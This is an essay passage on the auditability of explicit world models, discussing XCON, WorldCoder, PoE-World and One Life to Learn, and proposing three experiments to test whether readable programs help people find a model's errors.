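People wrote nearly all the rules in these systems, at great expense. Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that this could never have worked. Cheng reasons that a set of readable rules that fully described a language model would amount to an expert system, a rule-based program like XCON. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set of rules exists, and the valuable part of a model is the part that rules can't capture.

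The argument generalizes too quickly from the expert systems people built to every possible set of rules. XCON had 6,200 rules because people had to think of them and type them in. A machine could write billions of individually readable rules, and the history of expert systems doesn't show what those could or couldn't do. Cheng's claim that experts know more than they can state is better supported. DEC's engineers are a good example, although they could usually state the missing rule after seeing an incorrect diagram.

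In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis explains the failures differently. He thinks searching directly through explicit structures is a bad way to learn because the right ones are so hard to find. He therefore wants a process that ends in an explicit model, whatever kind of learning it uses on the way.

Small versions of this exist. In WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes a Python program that predicts what will happen in a simple environment. After an agent plays in the environment, the language model repairs the program until it reproduces what the agent saw. The agent then uses the program to plan. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, about 50 moves of experience were enough, whereas a conventional learning system needed more than two million.

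WorldCoder assumes that the world is deterministic and that its input arrives as a list of objects. If the agent hasn't yet received a reward, the language model searches for a program in which some reward is reachable, even if parts of that program are guesses, so that the agent has something to try. This is a sensible way to explore, but an auditor can't tell from the code which lines are based on observation and which are guesses.

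PoE-World (2025), from a team that again included Tang and Ellis, handles environments that are partly random. Its model consists of many small programs, called experts, and each one describes one regularity. To predict what happens next, the system multiplies their probabilities together after raising each to the power of a weight learned from data:

probability of an outcome ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × ...

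Suppose a character in a video game stands next to a wall and the player presses "right". The button expert gives a 90% chance that the character moves and a 10% chance that it stays. The wall expert gives 5% and 95%. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.045 for moving and 0.095 for staying, so the model predicts a 68% chance that the character stays. If the wall expert's weight is 0.5, the products are 0.201 and 0.097, and the model predicts a 67% chance that the character walks into the wall.

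Both experts are a few lines long, and a reader would agree with each. But whether the model allows characters to walk through walls depends on a number that isn't in either program. This is easy to work out with two experts, but when many affect the same character, the reader has to add up weighted evidence, as with Lipton's flu formula.

The PoE-World team used its model to plan in unseen levels of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, after only a short demonstration of each, and put the programs online for anyone to read. One Life to Learn (Zaid Khan and others, October 2025) used a richer game, which the agent explores without instructions and with only one life. The project's model is a collection of laws, each of which applies only when its condition holds, much like a rule in XCON. It beat the strongest competing method in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

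All three projects tested how well the model predicts or how well an agent plays using it, but not whether someone who had read the programs could foresee their mistakes. The models describe games that people wrote as programs, so a correct and fairly short program was certain to exist. We can't be sure that one exists for a hospital or an economy.

### How to find out whether the comparison holds

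XCON suggests that large knowledge bases behave like large codebases, but it is a single system, and its rules partly served as program instructions. Three measurements would provide more evidence. The first would take a few hundred of a knowledge base's wrong conclusions and collect the statements behind each one. Judges would see these statements shuffled, without the conclusion, and mark each one true or false on its own.

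If most wrong conclusions rest on a statement that the judges reject, then reading elements one at a time finds the errors, and knowledge bases are easier to audit than code. If the judges accept every statement behind, say, 70% of the wrong conclusions, then the errors come from missing exceptions, terms that change meaning and tie-breaking between rules, and the lessons from software apply almost unchanged. Some judges should see neutral names in place of the suggestive ones, to show how much of the judges' agreement comes from the names.

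The second measurement is how many answers an edit changes unintentionally. DEC had a large stock of old orders, and any owner of a knowledge base could collect a similar set of questions. Before each edit, the maintainer would list the answers that should change. A program would then ask all the questions again and count the changed answers that were not on the list. Yin and colleagues found that 15% to 24% of code repairs were faulty, which gives a rough comparison. Repeating the count as the knowledge base grows from 1,000 statements to 10,000 and 100,000 would show whether size itself is the problem.

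The third experiment would suit machine-written models. One group would spend an hour reading the program, and another would spend an hour watching the model's predictions in familiar levels of a game. Both groups would then predict where the model will go wrong in new levels. If the readers do no better than the watchers, the program's readability isn't helping with the task that matters most to an auditor. The experiment would be easy to run with PoE-World's published programs, and should be repeated with models ten and a hundred times as long.
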